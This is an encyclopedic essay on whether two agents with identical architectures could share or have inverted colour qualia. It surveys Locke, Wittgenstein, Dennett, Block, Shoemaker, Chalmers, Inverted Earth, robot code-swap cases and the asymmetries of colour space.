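# Whether Qualia Can Be Shared or Inverted Between Agents with Identical Architectures

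## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The inverted spectrum is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind in which two perceivers agree about the colour of everything but have different experiences when they look at the same thing. The English philosopher John Locke gave the first explicit version in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He imagined that a violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men would still call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and they would tell the flowers apart equally well. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, because one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to see what appears there. He also thought that different people's ideas of colour are very nearly alike, and claimed to have many reasons for this but gave none. The French philosopher Nicolas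 Malebranche, who had described a similar case about fifteen years earlier, guessed that people's experiences of red, yellow and blue differ.

*Inverted Qualia*, Alex Byrne's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that Locke's two men differ from birth, speak one language and behave alike. Many later versions keep these features. Locke attributed the difference to "the different Structure of our Organs", but that explanation is not available for two agents with the same architecture, and it is not obvious what else could make their experiences differ. An agent's architecture is its design, which includes its parts, what each part does and how they connect, but not anything the agent has learned. Two such agents both call a ripe tomato red. Their qualia are shared if the tomato gives both of them the same kind of experience (they need not have one experience between them).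 Their qualia are inverted if the experience one agent has when seeing red is systematically the kind the other has when seeing green.

### Qualia, neutral and loaded

A quale (plural qualia) is a property of an experience that makes it feel the way it does. In Byrne's example, seeing a crimson patch differs from seeing a vermilion or turquoise one, but is more like seeing the vermilion one. The experience of crimson therefore has a quale that the other two lack. It also shares a broader quale, which Byrne labels Q_R, with experiences of vermilion, blood, fire engines and ripe tomatoes. Qualia in this sense are properties of experiences, not of the objects experienced, so tomatoes would still be red if two people's qualia were swapped.

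The label "Q_R" names a property. The phrase "the property of being an experience of something that looks red" directs attention to that property but doesn't define it, much as "the last man to walk on the moon" can introduce the name "Eugene Cernan" to someone who has never heard it. If the phrase were a definition, any two agents to whom tomatoes look red would share Q_R simply because of how the term was defined. Some philosophers do think that Q_R is in fact the property of being an experience of something that looks red, but they have to argue for that claim.

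Much of the dispute over qualia comes from a stronger use of the word. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) drew four defining features of qualia from the philosophical tradition. They are ineffable, in that nobody can tell another person exactly how something tastes or looks to them. They are intrinsic, which seems to mean simple and unanalysable. They are private, so they cannot be tested from outside or compared between people. And the person who has them apprehends them directly. Dennett denies that anything fits this description, but he accepts that people have experiences and that those experiences have properties. He also grants that when someone experiences a thing one way and not another, some property of what is happening in that person makes it so. To test whether a reader holds the stronger notion, he describes a machine that analyses and classifies wine better than any human taster.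 Anyone who is sure that such a machine could never have what a person has on tasting wine believes in qualia in the sense that Dennett rejects.

Dennett also distrusts milder definitions. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had defined qualia as the phenomenal features by which experiences resemble and differ from one another, and Dennett asked which features those are. Physiological features do not count, apparently because he cannot introspect them. But he can introspect that some of his visual states tend to make him think of going to bed, and it is unclear whether that tendency counts as phenomenal. He suspects that "phenomenal" reintroduces the loaded notion under another name. The objection has some force, and it is a reason not to treat the neutral sense as perfectly clear. Still, the loaded senses are worse for the present purpose because they decide the answer in advance. If qualia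 are private by definition, nobody can compare them. If they are features that no amount of physical information includes, as Frank Jackson used the word, then physicalism is false before anyone has compared two agents.

### What "identical" can mean

"Identical architecture" is ambiguous in a way that matters more than any ambiguity in "quale". Take two robots, A and B, and grant for the sake of argument that both have colour experience. (A reader who doubts that any robot could may put two people in their place.) They might be alike in any of these ways:

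- They have the same behaviour: they respond alike to every stimulus they meet, and would respond alike to any other. What goes on between camera and response may be quite different in each.
- They have the same design but different learned contents. If the design assigns codes to colours in order of first meeting, a robot that meets a tomato before a leaf and a robot that meets a leaf before a tomato end up with opposite codes.
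- They are functional duplicates: each internal state of A has a counterpart in B with the same causes and the same effects, including effects on other internal states.
- They are physical duplicates, alike in every physical detail down to the charge in each memory cell.

"Identical architecture" most naturally means that two agents have the same design. This is a weak condition, since agents with the same design may have learned different things and so behave differently. Physical duplication is a much stronger condition. Physical duplicates are also functional duplicates, and functional duplicates behave alike, but neither implication holds in reverse.

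The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* restrict that ordering to creatures that live under the same basic laws of nature. A fair comparison also requires A and B to be in the same kind of surroundings. Ned Block, a leading defender of inversion, distinguishes "long-arm" functional roles, which include a state's external causes, such as tomatoes, from "short-arm" roles, which stop at the skin. Two physical duplicates in differently coloured worlds could have different long-arm roles.

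### What three theories imply

Behaviourists hold that mental states are nothing more than behaviour and dispositions to behave. One difficulty is that a belief alone does not determine behaviour. A man who believes it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain.

Functionalists fix this by counting relations among inner states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines each type of mental state by the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. In a deliberately crude example, the entry defines pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire prevents it, wincing. A kind of nerve activity may play this role in a human being. If a state of a silicon circuit played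 it in an android, the android would be in pain too.

Physicalists hold that the mental is nothing over and above the physical. Many are also functionalists. Others accept an identity thesis, on which each type of mental state is a type of neural state, so they hold that a system's mental states depend on what it is made of.

Philosophers compare these theories by means of supervenience. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), one set of properties supervenes on another just in case no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. The entry's illustration is a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, because that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical properties of the canvas. It need not have the same price or the same painter.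 For minds, write M(x) for all the mental properties of an agent x, and B(x), F(x) and P(x) for its behaviour (dispositions included), its functional organisation and its physical makeup. The three theories then imply, for any agents x and y, that necessarily:

- behaviourism: if B(x) = B(y), then M(x) = M(y)
- functionalism: if F(x) = F(y), then M(x) = M(y)
- physicalism: if P(x) = P(y), then M(x) = M(y)

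Physical duplicates are functional duplicates and functional duplicates behave alike, so the behaviourist claim implies the functionalist one, and the functionalist claim implies the physicalist one. Counterexamples travel in the opposite direction. One possible pair of functional duplicates with inverted qualia would refute functionalism and behaviourism together, and would leave physicalism standing if the pair differed physically. Applied to the four ways of being alike, the theories give these verdicts on whether two agents must have the same qualia:

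| How the agents are alike | Behaviourism | Functionalism | Physicalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | must be the same | may differ | may differ |
| Same design, different learned contents | may differ | may differ | may differ |
| Functional duplicates | must be the same | must be the same | may differ |
| Physical duplicates | must be the same | must be the same | must be the same |

"May differ" means only that the theory by itself does not rule out a difference. A physicalist who is also a functionalist will reach the same verdicts as other functionalists.

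Ross's *Spectrum Inversion*, a chapter for a handbook on colour, describes inversion arguments as sharing a single form. Each takes whatever someone offers as the explanation of how colours feel, then describes two perceivers who are alike in that respect but whose colour feelings are inverted. If such a pair is possible, the explanation fails.

The answer therefore depends on what "possible" means, and on what "cannot" means in the definition of supervenience. Sometimes "cannot" means "cannot, given the laws of nature". For example, a law of physics ties a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity, so two metals cannot differ in one alone, but on the usual view the law might have been different. In a stronger sense, "cannot" means that there is no possible way for something to be so. Almost everybody accepts that, given the laws of nature, physical duplicates cannot differ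 in their experiences. Even a dualist in the tradition of Descartes, who holds that the mind is not physical, can accept this. The disagreement is over whether physical duplicates cannot differ in their experiences in the stronger sense.

An inversion story might contain no contradiction that reflection could find and still describe something impossible. Most philosophers accept that gold could not have had an atomic number other than 79, yet nobody could have worked out that number by thought alone. Supervenience is also limited, because it means only that two sets of properties vary together. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience*, critics worried early on that it might merely indicate that one thing determines another, without being the determining relation itself. Showing that qualia supervene on functional organisation would not explain why a particular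 organisation goes with a particular quale.

### The double swap and the exact copy

Each robot has a camera that writes a colour code into a register, and every other part of the robot reads colours from that register. In robot A, red things produce code 17 and green things produce code 42.

In the first case, the double swap, an engineer exchanges B's two codes at the camera, so that a tomato produces 42 and a leaf produces 17. If she stopped there, B would call tomatoes green, so she exchanges the codes again wherever B uses them. The speech routine now outputs "red" when it reads 42, B's records of past tomatoes contain 42, and any routine that compares colours for similarity treats 42 exactly as A's routine treats 17. The two exchanges cancel if she misses no routine, but missing even one would reveal the swap.

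We can state this exactly with a machine table, which Hilary Putnam used to model the mind in early versions of functionalism. Each line has the form "in state S with input I, go to state S′ and produce output O". Let π be the operation that exchanges 17 and 42 wherever they occur in a state. Applying π to every state in A's table, while leaving the inputs and outputs unchanged, gives B's table. If A starts in state S, B starts in π(S), and both receive the same inputs, then whenever A is in a state T, B is in π(T), and the two produce the same outputs. Every state of A has its counterpart in B, so the robots are functional duplicates.

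The robots are not physical duplicates. An engineer who reads their registers while both look at a tomato finds 17 in one and 42 in the other. This is consistent with the claim that inversion is undetectable, which, as Ross explains, usually concerns what shows in ordinary situations, such as what people say about coloured things. Block allows that neurophysiology could detect an inversion. It is harder to know what the different readings mean for the robots' experiences. If a quale corresponds to the physical state, B has the experience on seeing tomatoes that A has on seeing leaves. If it corresponds to the role, their experiences are the same, because 17 and 42 play the same role.

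Whether B still has A's architecture depends on how the engineer does the work. Adding a pair of translating circuits, for example, would give B parts that A lacks. But two robots that number colours in the order they see them could leave the factory identical and acquire opposite codes without an engineer, because the first plant each one saw was a different colour.

In the second case B is an exact copy of A, with the same codes and the same charge in every cell, looking at the same kind of tomato in the same light. No physical difference inside B could account for a difference in experience. Their histories still differ, as with the forged El Greco, because B did not live through the events that its memory records. A theorist who thinks that the past causes of a state help to fix its quale could allow A and B to differ and remain a physicalist, because history is physical too. If their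 histories also match, their experiences can differ only if experience can vary without any physical difference. According to notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Peacocke called a hypothesis of this kind the "most extreme form" of the inverted spectrum and argued that it is spurious.

### Five answers

The two cases separate the main positions.

- Inversion is possible even for physical duplicates, so an exact copy of A could have had, on seeing a tomato, the experience A has on seeing a leaf.
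- Inversion is possible only for functional duplicates that differ physically, as Shoemaker held when he identified particular colour feelings with neurophysiological properties, so the double swap might invert B's qualia and exact copying could not.
- Inversion is not possible for functional duplicates, because the role fixes the experience, and B therefore shares A's qualia in both cases.
- Comparing the qualia of different agents is meaningless, although comparing one agent's qualia at different times is not, a position that Shoemaker named the Frege–Schlick view.
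- There are no qualia of the disputed kind, so the robots have none to share or exchange, and what needs explaining, according to the illusionists who take this line, is why an agent would believe that it had them.

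## Thought experiments in which two agents' colours are swapped

The best-known case for inverted qualia between agents starts with a change in one person. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who is puzzled to find that today he sees everything red as blue and everything blue as red. The man says that this looks strange, and he remarks how cold the glowing coal looks and how warm the clear sky. Wittgenstein thought that we would be inclined to believe him and would know what he meant by "red" and "blue", since he had always used the words as everyone else does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which follows Shoemaker, this appears to be the first discussion of an intrapersonal inversion.

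The man's inversion is easy to accept because he notices it and says so. Wittgenstein did not accept that some people might always have had a different sensation of red from others, with no outward sign of the difference. In *Wittgenstein and Qualia* (2007), Block called the man's case innocuous and the hidden, lifelong kind dangerous, and argued that anyone who accepts the first has no good reason to reject the second.

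### From one changed person to two different people

Shoemaker had already made an argument of this sort. If someone's colour experience can differ from other people's at one time in his life, he reasoned, it can differ from theirs throughout his life. Byrne breaks the reasoning into four steps:

1. Someone's colour qualia could invert overnight, as in Wittgenstein's case.
2. If that could happen, the same person could relearn the colour words, so that he again calls coals red and the sky blue, while remembering that they used to look very different.
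3. If that could happen, he could afterwards forget how things used to look. He would then behave exactly as he would have behaved if he had lost those memories without any inversion.
4. If that could happen, someone could have inverted qualia from birth, and nothing in his behaviour would ever reveal it.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either disbelieve Wittgenstein's man or say which of the three conditionals fails.

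Block (1995), in *Qualia*, imagines surgeons putting colour-inverting devices into your retinas, or into the first relay station between the retina and the rest of the brain. In a later version that Ross retells, you say the next day that strawberries seem to have turned green. After a few years you call them red again, with some effort, to fit in. Eventually the effort disappears, but you still remember that strawberries once looked the way limes look now. Decades after the operation you lose that memory too. Block writes about one person, addressed as "you", because the patient can report the change for as long as he remembers it.

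Robot A from the double swap can go through the same history. An engineer exchanges codes 17 and 42 only at its camera, so tomatoes now produce 42 and A calls them green. She then retrains the speech routine to output "red" when it reads 42. A's old records of tomatoes still contain 17, so A reports a mismatch when it compares today's tomato with a recorded one. If she erases the records, the reports stop. A robot that had these codes and this speech routine from the beginning would be robot B. This story is plainly coherent as an account of codes. It is also an account of qualia only if the quale stays with the code while the engineer changes everything that reads the code, and a critic need not accept that.

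Critics have attacked every stage. According to Block, Georges Rey objects to the adapted stage, Stephen White to the stage after amnesia, and Dennett to both the overnight change and the adaptation. Block thinks the adapted stage is the most vulnerable, because a functionalist can doubt that what it is like to see red things stays the same while so many responses to red things change. The amnesia seems less of a problem, because forgetting how tomatoes used to look does not obviously change how they look now. But it might still not produce a perfect match in behaviour, because the similarities and differences among the colours humans see are not symmetrical. Moving to an inversion from birth replaces a comparison within one life with a comparison between two people, and the Frege–Schlick view holds that comparisons between people make no sense.

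Some readers of Wittgenstein object to the whole progression. Stern, in *Wittgenstein on the Inverted Spectrum*, takes Wittgenstein's view to be that the interpersonal inverted spectrum is not a hypothesis. On this reading, it is a mistake to say that he refutes it by drawing absurd consequences from it, because that would concede that we understand the assumption. Ma (2021), in *The Inverted Spectrum, Qualia, and Wittgenstein's Grammatical Analysis*, contends that Block's argument begs the question. The objection has some weight. In the overnight case, the man's bewilderment and his remarks about coals give "it looks the way blue things used to look" a use that everybody can follow. By the last step nobody is bewildered or remarks on anything, so a reader who thought that such remarks gave the phrase its meaning will not agree that the supposition is still the same. Block needs the man's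 reports to be evidence of an inversion that could also exist without them. That is a natural interpretation of the reports, but Wittgenstein's example does not require it.

### Changed qualia or changed memories

Dennett raises a different objection, using a case about taste. Chase and Sanborn are tasters employed to keep the flavour of Maxwell House coffee constant. Both loved the coffee when they joined the firm, but neither likes it now. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards have not changed, but the coffee tastes different to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some later part of his perceptual machinery.

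Chase may be right. Alternatively, his standards may have stayed fixed while his qualia drifted too slowly for him to notice, and his memory of the old taste drifted with them. Or both his standards and his qualia may have changed a little. The same possibilities apply to Sanborn. Dennett allows that some evidence would bear on the matter. For example, if Chase fails to recognise coffees in blind tastings only minutes apart, his claim to remember a taste for six years looks doubtful. But Chase cannot settle the question by attending to his coffee, because he has today's taste and today's memory and no independent access to the old taste.

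Dennett makes the same point about colour with two operations. One swaps signals early in the visual pathway, and the other changes only the links through which the patient accesses his memories of colour. Either patient wakes up insisting that grass has changed colour, although on the ordinary view only one of them has inverted qualia. In robot A, the engineer could produce the same mismatch by swapping the codes at the camera or in the old records.

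This objection is most damaging at the adapted stage of the four-step argument. By then the patient calls tomatoes red without effort, sorts them with blood and fire engines, and reacts to them as he did before the operation, but he still claims that they look the way leaves used to look. He may be right, or his qualia may have returned to normal along with his responses, leaving him with a false memory of his earlier qualia. Dennett compares him to people who wear spectacles that turn the visual field upside down and who learn within days to move about successfully. Someone could ask them whether they have turned the visual field the right way up again or adjusted everything else to fit an inverted one, but Dennett sees no reason to insist that this question must have a right answer.

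One of Block's replies is that believers in qualia should reject a doctrine Dennett attributes to them, that nobody can be wrong about their own qualia. Block holds that beliefs about qualia can be mistaken and that science can investigate qualia. On this view, Chase's predicament shows that he doesn't know whether his qualia changed, and leaves open whether they did. Block also counts the patient's testimony as evidence, and he thinks telling the story in stages helps because an opponent has to say where it goes wrong.

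It is unclear how science could decide whether two people's colour qualia are inverted. Suppose that red things cause what Block calls X-oscillations in one area of your visual cortex and green things cause Y-oscillations, and that in someone else the arrangement is reversed. A defender of inversion ties the quale to the local oscillation. A functionalist ties it to a wider brain state, which includes the tendency to class a thing with blood and fire engines, and so counts your X-oscillations and the other person's Y-oscillations as two ways of having the same experience. Block concedes that this leaves the defender "stymied". Defenders of inversion usually emphasise that nothing known about the brain explains why an experience feels as it does, so they have little basis for insisting that the feeling depends on the local state rather than the wider one.

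This is why Block turns to a single patient. The patient's testimony helps in the first days after the operation, when their memories and habits have not yet changed. But adaptation then changes the wider state and not the local one, so the choice between them has to be made again, and the only witness is someone whose memory is in question. Dennett's objection therefore removes the argument's best evidence when that evidence matters most, but it does not show that the supposed inversion is incoherent. Two hypotheses can differ even if the person they concern cannot tell which is true, unless one assumes that a claim nobody can check has no content.

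### Arguments against functionalism and physicalism

In 1972 Block and Jerry Fodor used inversion against functionalism, and in particular against Putnam's machine-table version. They also invented the phrase "inverted qualia". The argument has two premises:

- If functionalism is true, functional duplicates must be mentally alike.
- There could be two functional duplicates who are both looking at a ripe tomato and whose experiences have different qualia.

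It follows that functionalism is false. The first premise states what functionalism implies, so the argument depends on the second. Block and Fodor defended the second premise by appealing to the "conceptual coherence" of the scenario, and they were not persuaded by the standard objection that nobody could verify such an inversion. They claimed only to have a serious prima facie argument.

The four-step argument does not establish the second premise, because it yields two people who behave alike, and functionalists have always allowed that such people can differ mentally. Byrne adds that nobody has worked out a detailed functionalist theory of any mental state, and that a realistic one would be extremely complicated. It is therefore hard to be sure that a case imagined in a few sentences involves functional duplicates. In the surgery story, the best reason to believe in a difference of qualia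 is that the patient reports one, but while he is reporting it he is not a functional duplicate of his earlier self. The double swap, by contrast, guarantees functional duplicates but not a difference of qualia.

A stronger argument replaces "functional duplicates" with "physical duplicates" and concludes that physicalism is false. Its best-known defender is David Chalmers, who describes in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) an inverted twin who is physically identical to him but sees blue where he sees red. Any account of the physical processes in Chalmers applies equally to the twin, so he argues that no such account can explain why his own experience is of one kind and not the other.

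Chalmers makes a similar point with a computer that is about as intelligent as a dog and sorts colours much as people do, putting things we call red in one category and things we call green in another. Someone might know every detail of its circuits and still wonder whether it experiences anything when it looks at a rose and, if so, whether the experience has the same quality as ours. He thinks the physical facts do not entail an answer to either question. However, he uses other thought experiments to argue that systems with the same functional organisation have the same kind of experience in the actual world, so he does not expect to find an inverted twin there.

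Ross considers extending the surgery story to physical duplicates. After you have adapted, a surgeon finds that your brain has undone the operation by itself, yet red things still look the way green things looked before the operation. If so, your brain is physically the same as it was before the operation, but your qualia are inverted. This is much less convincing than the original story, because you now say that strawberries look the way limes used to look, which you would not have said before the operation. Unless speech has no physical cause, something in your brain must still be different. The obvious candidate is your memory, and if your visual system is back to normal but your memory is not, Dennett's diagnosis that you misremember the old look is the better one.

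Block rejects inversion between physical duplicates as well. He agrees that one can imagine it, but thinks any materialist should accept that qualia supervene on physical constitution. He argues that the case for inversion between functional duplicates is stronger, since for all anyone knows robotics or genetic engineering could produce it, and we can be surer that something is possible if we can see how to make it actual. The comparison is fair, but we can see only how to make a pair of agents whose internal states have exchanged roles. Functionalists dispute that such a pair would have inverted qualia.

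### From conceivable to possible

As the example of gold showed, an inversion story can be conceivable without being possible. Block and Fodor's argument and the argument against physicalism both need inversion to be possible, not just conceivable. A functionalist can therefore grant that thought alone could not rule out the inverted pair and still deny that such a pair could exist.

Part of Chalmers's case does not rely on the premise that whatever is conceivable is possible. He holds that a physical explanation succeeds only if the physical facts imply the fact to be explained in a way that reflection could discover. Life meets this condition. Nobody can coherently conceive of a physical replica of a living creature, in the same surroundings, that is not alive, and life has no counterpart to the inverted spectrum. Once biologists have explained how a creature adapts, reproduces and metabolises,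 no question remains about why it is alive. But if we can conceive of the inverted twin, a question remains about why red things look as they do. This reasoning does not refute physicalism. Ross reports that Joseph Levine, who formulated the problem of this explanatory gap, stops there and treats inversion as a difficulty for what materialists can explain, not as a reason to give up materialism. Chalmers goes on to argue that materialism is false, and for that he needs a link between what is conceivable and what is possible.

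The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that if conceivability does establish possibility, zombies would refute functionalism more simply than inversion. A zombie, in the philosophical sense, is a duplicate of a conscious being but has no experience. Zombies are at least as easy to conceive of, and they raise no questions about adaptation, memory or the arrangement of the colours. Some defenders of inversion rely on a positive intuition that it is possible, not just on the absence of contradiction. Byrne replies that such intuitions are not very discriminating, because they also favour thinking rocks and minds without bodies, which functionalists regard as impossible.

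The remaining defence is that inversion is biologically possible, and so closer to the actual human case than zombies are. But human colour vision may not allow an inversion, and when Block considers this he appeals, as Shoemaker had, to a race of creatures much like us whose physiology would allow one. He remarks that functionalists can hardly be content with a theory that holds for our experiences but fails for theirs. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the advantage of being close to the human case.

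Byrne's point shows that an argument against functionalism does not need inversion. It matters less to the question of whether two agents of one design share their qualia. A zombie would show that an agent's organisation does not guarantee that it has any experience, while an inverted pair would show that organisation does not determine which experience it has. One can believe that inverted pairs are possible while denying that zombies are. Shoemaker, for example, held that inversion is coherent but zombies are not.

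### Inverted Earth

Adaptation was the most serious problem for the surgery case, so Block devised a case in which the subject has nothing to adapt to. Inverted Earth is a planet like ours, except that everything has the complementary colour. The sky is yellow and grass is red, though snow is still white and coal is still black. Its inhabitants also swap their colour words, so they call their yellow sky "blue". Kidnappers drug you, put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes, change your body's pigments and leave you in your counterpart's bed on Inverted Earth. When you wake up, you notice no difference, because the lenses make the yellow sky look blue to you and everybody else calls it "blue" too.

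At first you are wrong about the colours of things, because your word "blue" still means blue. Block argues that after enough years among the natives, your words and beliefs come to mean what theirs mean. You are then right to call the sky "blue", because your word now means yellow. This is the converse of an inverted spectrum, because your qualia, he claims, stay the same while what your experiences are about, and how they connect you to coloured things, are inverted.

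The Inverted Earth case is meant to refute the form of functionalism that defines an experience by its long-arm role. On that theory, an experience has the quale of red if and only if red things cause it in the right circumstances and it plays the right part in thought and action concerning red things. On Inverted Earth, red grass causes the experiences you used to have when you saw green grass. Those experiences come to have the long-arm role of red but, if Block is right, keep the quale of green. The case is also meant to refute theories on which what an experience represents fixes its quale, at least those on which representation depends on an experience's normal causes.

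In Block's version with twins, one twin stays on Earth and the other grows up on Inverted Earth with inverting lenses that he received at birth. When each looks at his own sky, their brains can be in the same state, down to the molecules. If qualia depend only on what is in the brain, the twins have the same qualia while seeing differently coloured skies. But if each were asked to match his sky to a paint chip made on Earth, one would choose a blue chip and the other a yellow one. Similarly, if two robots are alike behind the camera but one has an inverting filter and inverted surroundings, they may share all their colour qualia and disagree about every paint sample they exchange.

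A functionalist might fall back on the short-arm, or internal, role, which the twins do share. Block asks which internal role could make an experience one of red rather than green. A natural answer appeals to the subject's beliefs, such as the belief that blood is red. In response, Block imagines a person raised in a room where a computer controls the colour of everything and nothing keeps its colour for more than ten seconds. This person could experience colours without having any standing beliefs that distinguish them. The example undermines definitions based on standing beliefs, but not others, such as those based on similarities and differences between colours.

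Block's argument depends on the traveller's qualia staying the same. He offers two reasons to think they do: the traveller notices no change when he wakes up, and qualia supervene on the brain. Those who think that qualia depend partly on the subject's normal surroundings will accept neither. They can agree that nothing changes on the first morning and hold that the qualia shift over the years, as the meanings of the traveller's words do. He would not notice, because his memories would shift as well. Block therefore faces the same problem as Chase, since he needs the qualia to have stayed constant and the subject's own impression that they did cannot prove it.

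Gary Bartlett's *On the Correct Treatment of Inverted Earth* (2008) attributes much of the controversy in this debate to confusion about who has to prove what, and from which premises. He concludes that the case is a more serious problem than people generally suppose for theories that explain an experience's quale by what it represents, and what it represents by its usual external causes. Ross describes one possible defence, which is that what an experience represents depends on the function it acquired by evolution. A few decades on Inverted Earth would not change that function, so the experience would still represent the old colours. Fiona Macpherson objects that the traveller's beliefs would change even if his experiences did not, so he would be systematically wrong about how things currently look to him.

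If qualia depend only on an agent's internal makeup, physical duplicates have the same qualia even in surroundings of opposite colours. If qualia also depend on surroundings or history, internally identical agents can have different qualia, and this difference would not refute physicalism.

### A simulated agent seen from outside

*A Puzzle about Further Facts* (Conitzer 2018) describes cases in which colours could clearly be inverted without changing a world's physics. In one, a woman called Fonda enters a computer lab where a machine is simulating a world full of agents, and a monitor shows that world from the perspective of one of them, Alpha. Fonda works out the laws of the simulated world, then realises that the program must also contain code that determines how Alpha's view appears on the screen. A programmer could change this code so that what now appears red appeared blue, while leaving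 the simulated laws and starting conditions the same. Conitzer calls how the view appears a further fact, meaning one that the physics of the simulated world leaves open.

In his next case, Fonda wears a virtual-reality headset and becomes so absorbed that she forgets everything about the outside world, including who she is and what colour grass is. She reasons as before that the sky could have appeared to her in the colour the ground has now. In the last case, which involves no simulation, Fonda walks outside, looks at our sky and draws the same conclusion about our universe.

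Conitzer asks where, if anywhere, her reasoning stops being sound along this series. It seems sound in the monitor case, and he can find no difference between her evidence in the headset and in ordinary life that a small change to the story would not remove. He therefore thinks that someone who wants to resist her conclusion about our own world should say that her reasoning already fails in the headset. Her conclusion there is true, because changing a few lines of code would invert her colours, so the critic has to argue that she is not justified in believing it. The critic's reason would be that, for all she can tell, the way colours appear follows from the laws of the world around her. Conitzer infers that if our position is like hers, we cannot know for certain that qualia supervene on the physical facts, but he does not claim that they do not.

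The analogy rests on some large assumptions. The experience in question is Fonda's, and Conitzer sets aside whether Alpha has any. Changing the display code alters what a spectator sees but gives no reason to think that anything changes for Alpha, so the case does not supply two simulated agents of the same design with inverted qualia of their own. The analogy also requires "physical" to mean physical within the simulation. In the physics of Fonda's world, changing the code changes the light from the screen and the activity in her brain, and a physicalist can accept all of that. Conitzer has good reason to insist on the narrower meaning, because a physicalist about our world should not be able to win by counting souls outside the universe as part of a wider physics. But this means that the headset case places a spectator outside the simulated physics by construction, and Fonda would need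 to find out whether anything is related to our own physics as she is to Alpha's.

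## Which swaps leave every relation between colours unchanged

An inverted twin, whose colour experiences differ systematically from other people's, must still call tomatoes red. Like them, she must also say that a tomato looks more like an orange than like a lime, that orange seems to be a mixture of red and yellow, and that a vivid lemon yellow is lighter than a vivid blue. Only some exchanges of colours could leave all of these judgements unchanged.

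The robots in the double swap faced no such restriction, because two codes are alike only if the comparing routines treat them as alike, and the engineer changed those routines too. On the usual view, though, the likeness between two experiences comes from how they feel. Suppose a woman has the quale of green when she looks at an orange and the quale of orange when she looks at a leaf, but is otherwise normal. The orange gives her an experience quite unlike the one a tomato gives her. If she can tell how alike her experiences are, she will say that the orange and the tomato look very different in colour, which will reveal the swap.

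### Automorphisms

An automorphism is a rearrangement of a structure's elements that leaves every relation in the structure unchanged. Take three colours, red, orange and yellow, with orange midway between the other two, and write d(x, y) for how different x and y look:

- d(red, orange) = 1
- d(orange, yellow) = 1
- d(red, yellow) = 2

A rearrangement π sends each colour to one of the three, with no two colours going to the same one. It is an automorphism if d(π(x), π(y)) = d(x, y) for every pair of colours x and y. Of the six rearrangements, the one that leaves every colour in place is a trivial automorphism. Exchanging red and yellow is another automorphism, since both are at distance 1 from orange and at distance 2 from each other. The other four fail because they move orange out of the middle. For example, exchanging red and orange turns the pair red and yellow, at distance 2, into the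 pair orange and yellow, at distance 1.

If we add the relation "is lighter than", with yellow lighter than red, then exchanging red and yellow reverses this relation. Only the trivial automorphism remains, so the structure is asymmetrical. Adding a relation can remove automorphisms but never create one. Whether an undetectable inversion exists therefore depends on how many of people's possible colour judgements we include in the structure.

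### The asymmetries of human colour vision

Inversions are easy to find if we consider only hue. The Natural Color System places four unique hues, red, yellow, green and blue, at equal distances around a circle, with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow. Each unique hue has a shade that does not look like a mixture, whereas every orange and purple does. Turning the circle through 180° sends each hue to its opposite and preserves the difference between unique hues and mixtures. A 45° turn would send red to orange, and a twin with hues shifted this way would presumably report that a pure red thing looked like a mixture. Chalmers suggests exchanging the red–green axis with the yellow–blue axis, which also preserves the relations between hues.

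But colours also vary in lightness and saturation (vividness), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these dimensions to show that Locke's inversion would be detectable in an otherwise normal person. The most saturated yellow is lighter than the most saturated blue. After a half-turn of the hue circle, the twin would judge the most saturated shades of what she calls "blue" to be lighter than those of what she calls "yellow", the reverse of what everyone else says. There are also more distinguishable steps between red and blue than between green and yellow. A half-turn would therefore have to send several bluish reds to one yellowish green, and the twin would fail to tell apart colours that other people can distinguish.

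The vision scientist Stephen Palmer identified three inversions that avoid the problem of light yellows:

- reversing red and green only;
- reversing blue and yellow, and also black and white;
- reversing all three pairs.

The last two inversions swap vivid yellow with vivid blue, but they also swap light with dark, so the two changes compensate for each other. The uneven number of steps between hues is still a problem. The Munsell system, another standard arrangement of colours, has five equally spaced hues: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Going from blue to red takes two steps, because purple lies between them, while red to yellow, yellow to green and green to blue take one step each. Palmer's inversions, in the order listed, map the two-step gap between red and blue onto the gaps between green and blue, red and yellow, and green and yellow. Each of those gaps is one step, so none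 of the inversions is an automorphism on Munsell's spacing.

Colours are asymmetric in other ways too. Dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour, but dark blue still looks blue. A twin with blue and yellow swapped, and black and white swapped, would experience light blue on seeing chocolate and vivid blue on seeing a lemon, and would presumably find the two more alike than other people do. Similarly, a pale bluish red is pink, which looks different in kind from a vivid bluish red, while a pale greenish yellow looks much like a vivid one. Red also seems warm and blue cool.

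The number of steps between hues and the lightness of vivid yellow are better evidence than the naming of light red or the warmth of red, because they depend on which samples a person can tell apart and how she orders them, not on names or moods. Block suggests that people might readily name light red ("pink") but not light green because of the human genome, and that engineers might be able to change this. Red may seem warm because of its association with fire, although the encyclopedia leaves this open. Neil Campbell, whose abstract appears in the annotated bibliography *The Inverted Spectrum*, argues that feelings are part of what colours are like, so inverting the colours would invert the feelings and eventually show in behaviour. His argument is hard to assess without knowing which feelings would remain if the associations were different.

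### Creatures with more symmetrical senses

As Block and Shoemaker replied, asymmetries in human colour vision do not save functionalism if other creatures could lack them. Shoemaker's example of a more symmetrical sense is vision in black, white and grey, as in old films. Reversing the scale swaps each shade with its opposite but keeps neighbouring shades next to each other. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionalist reply 1*, generalises the reply to a creature with any sense that has a symmetrical range of qualities, which would raise the same problem for functionalism even if no one would call the case spectrum inversion.

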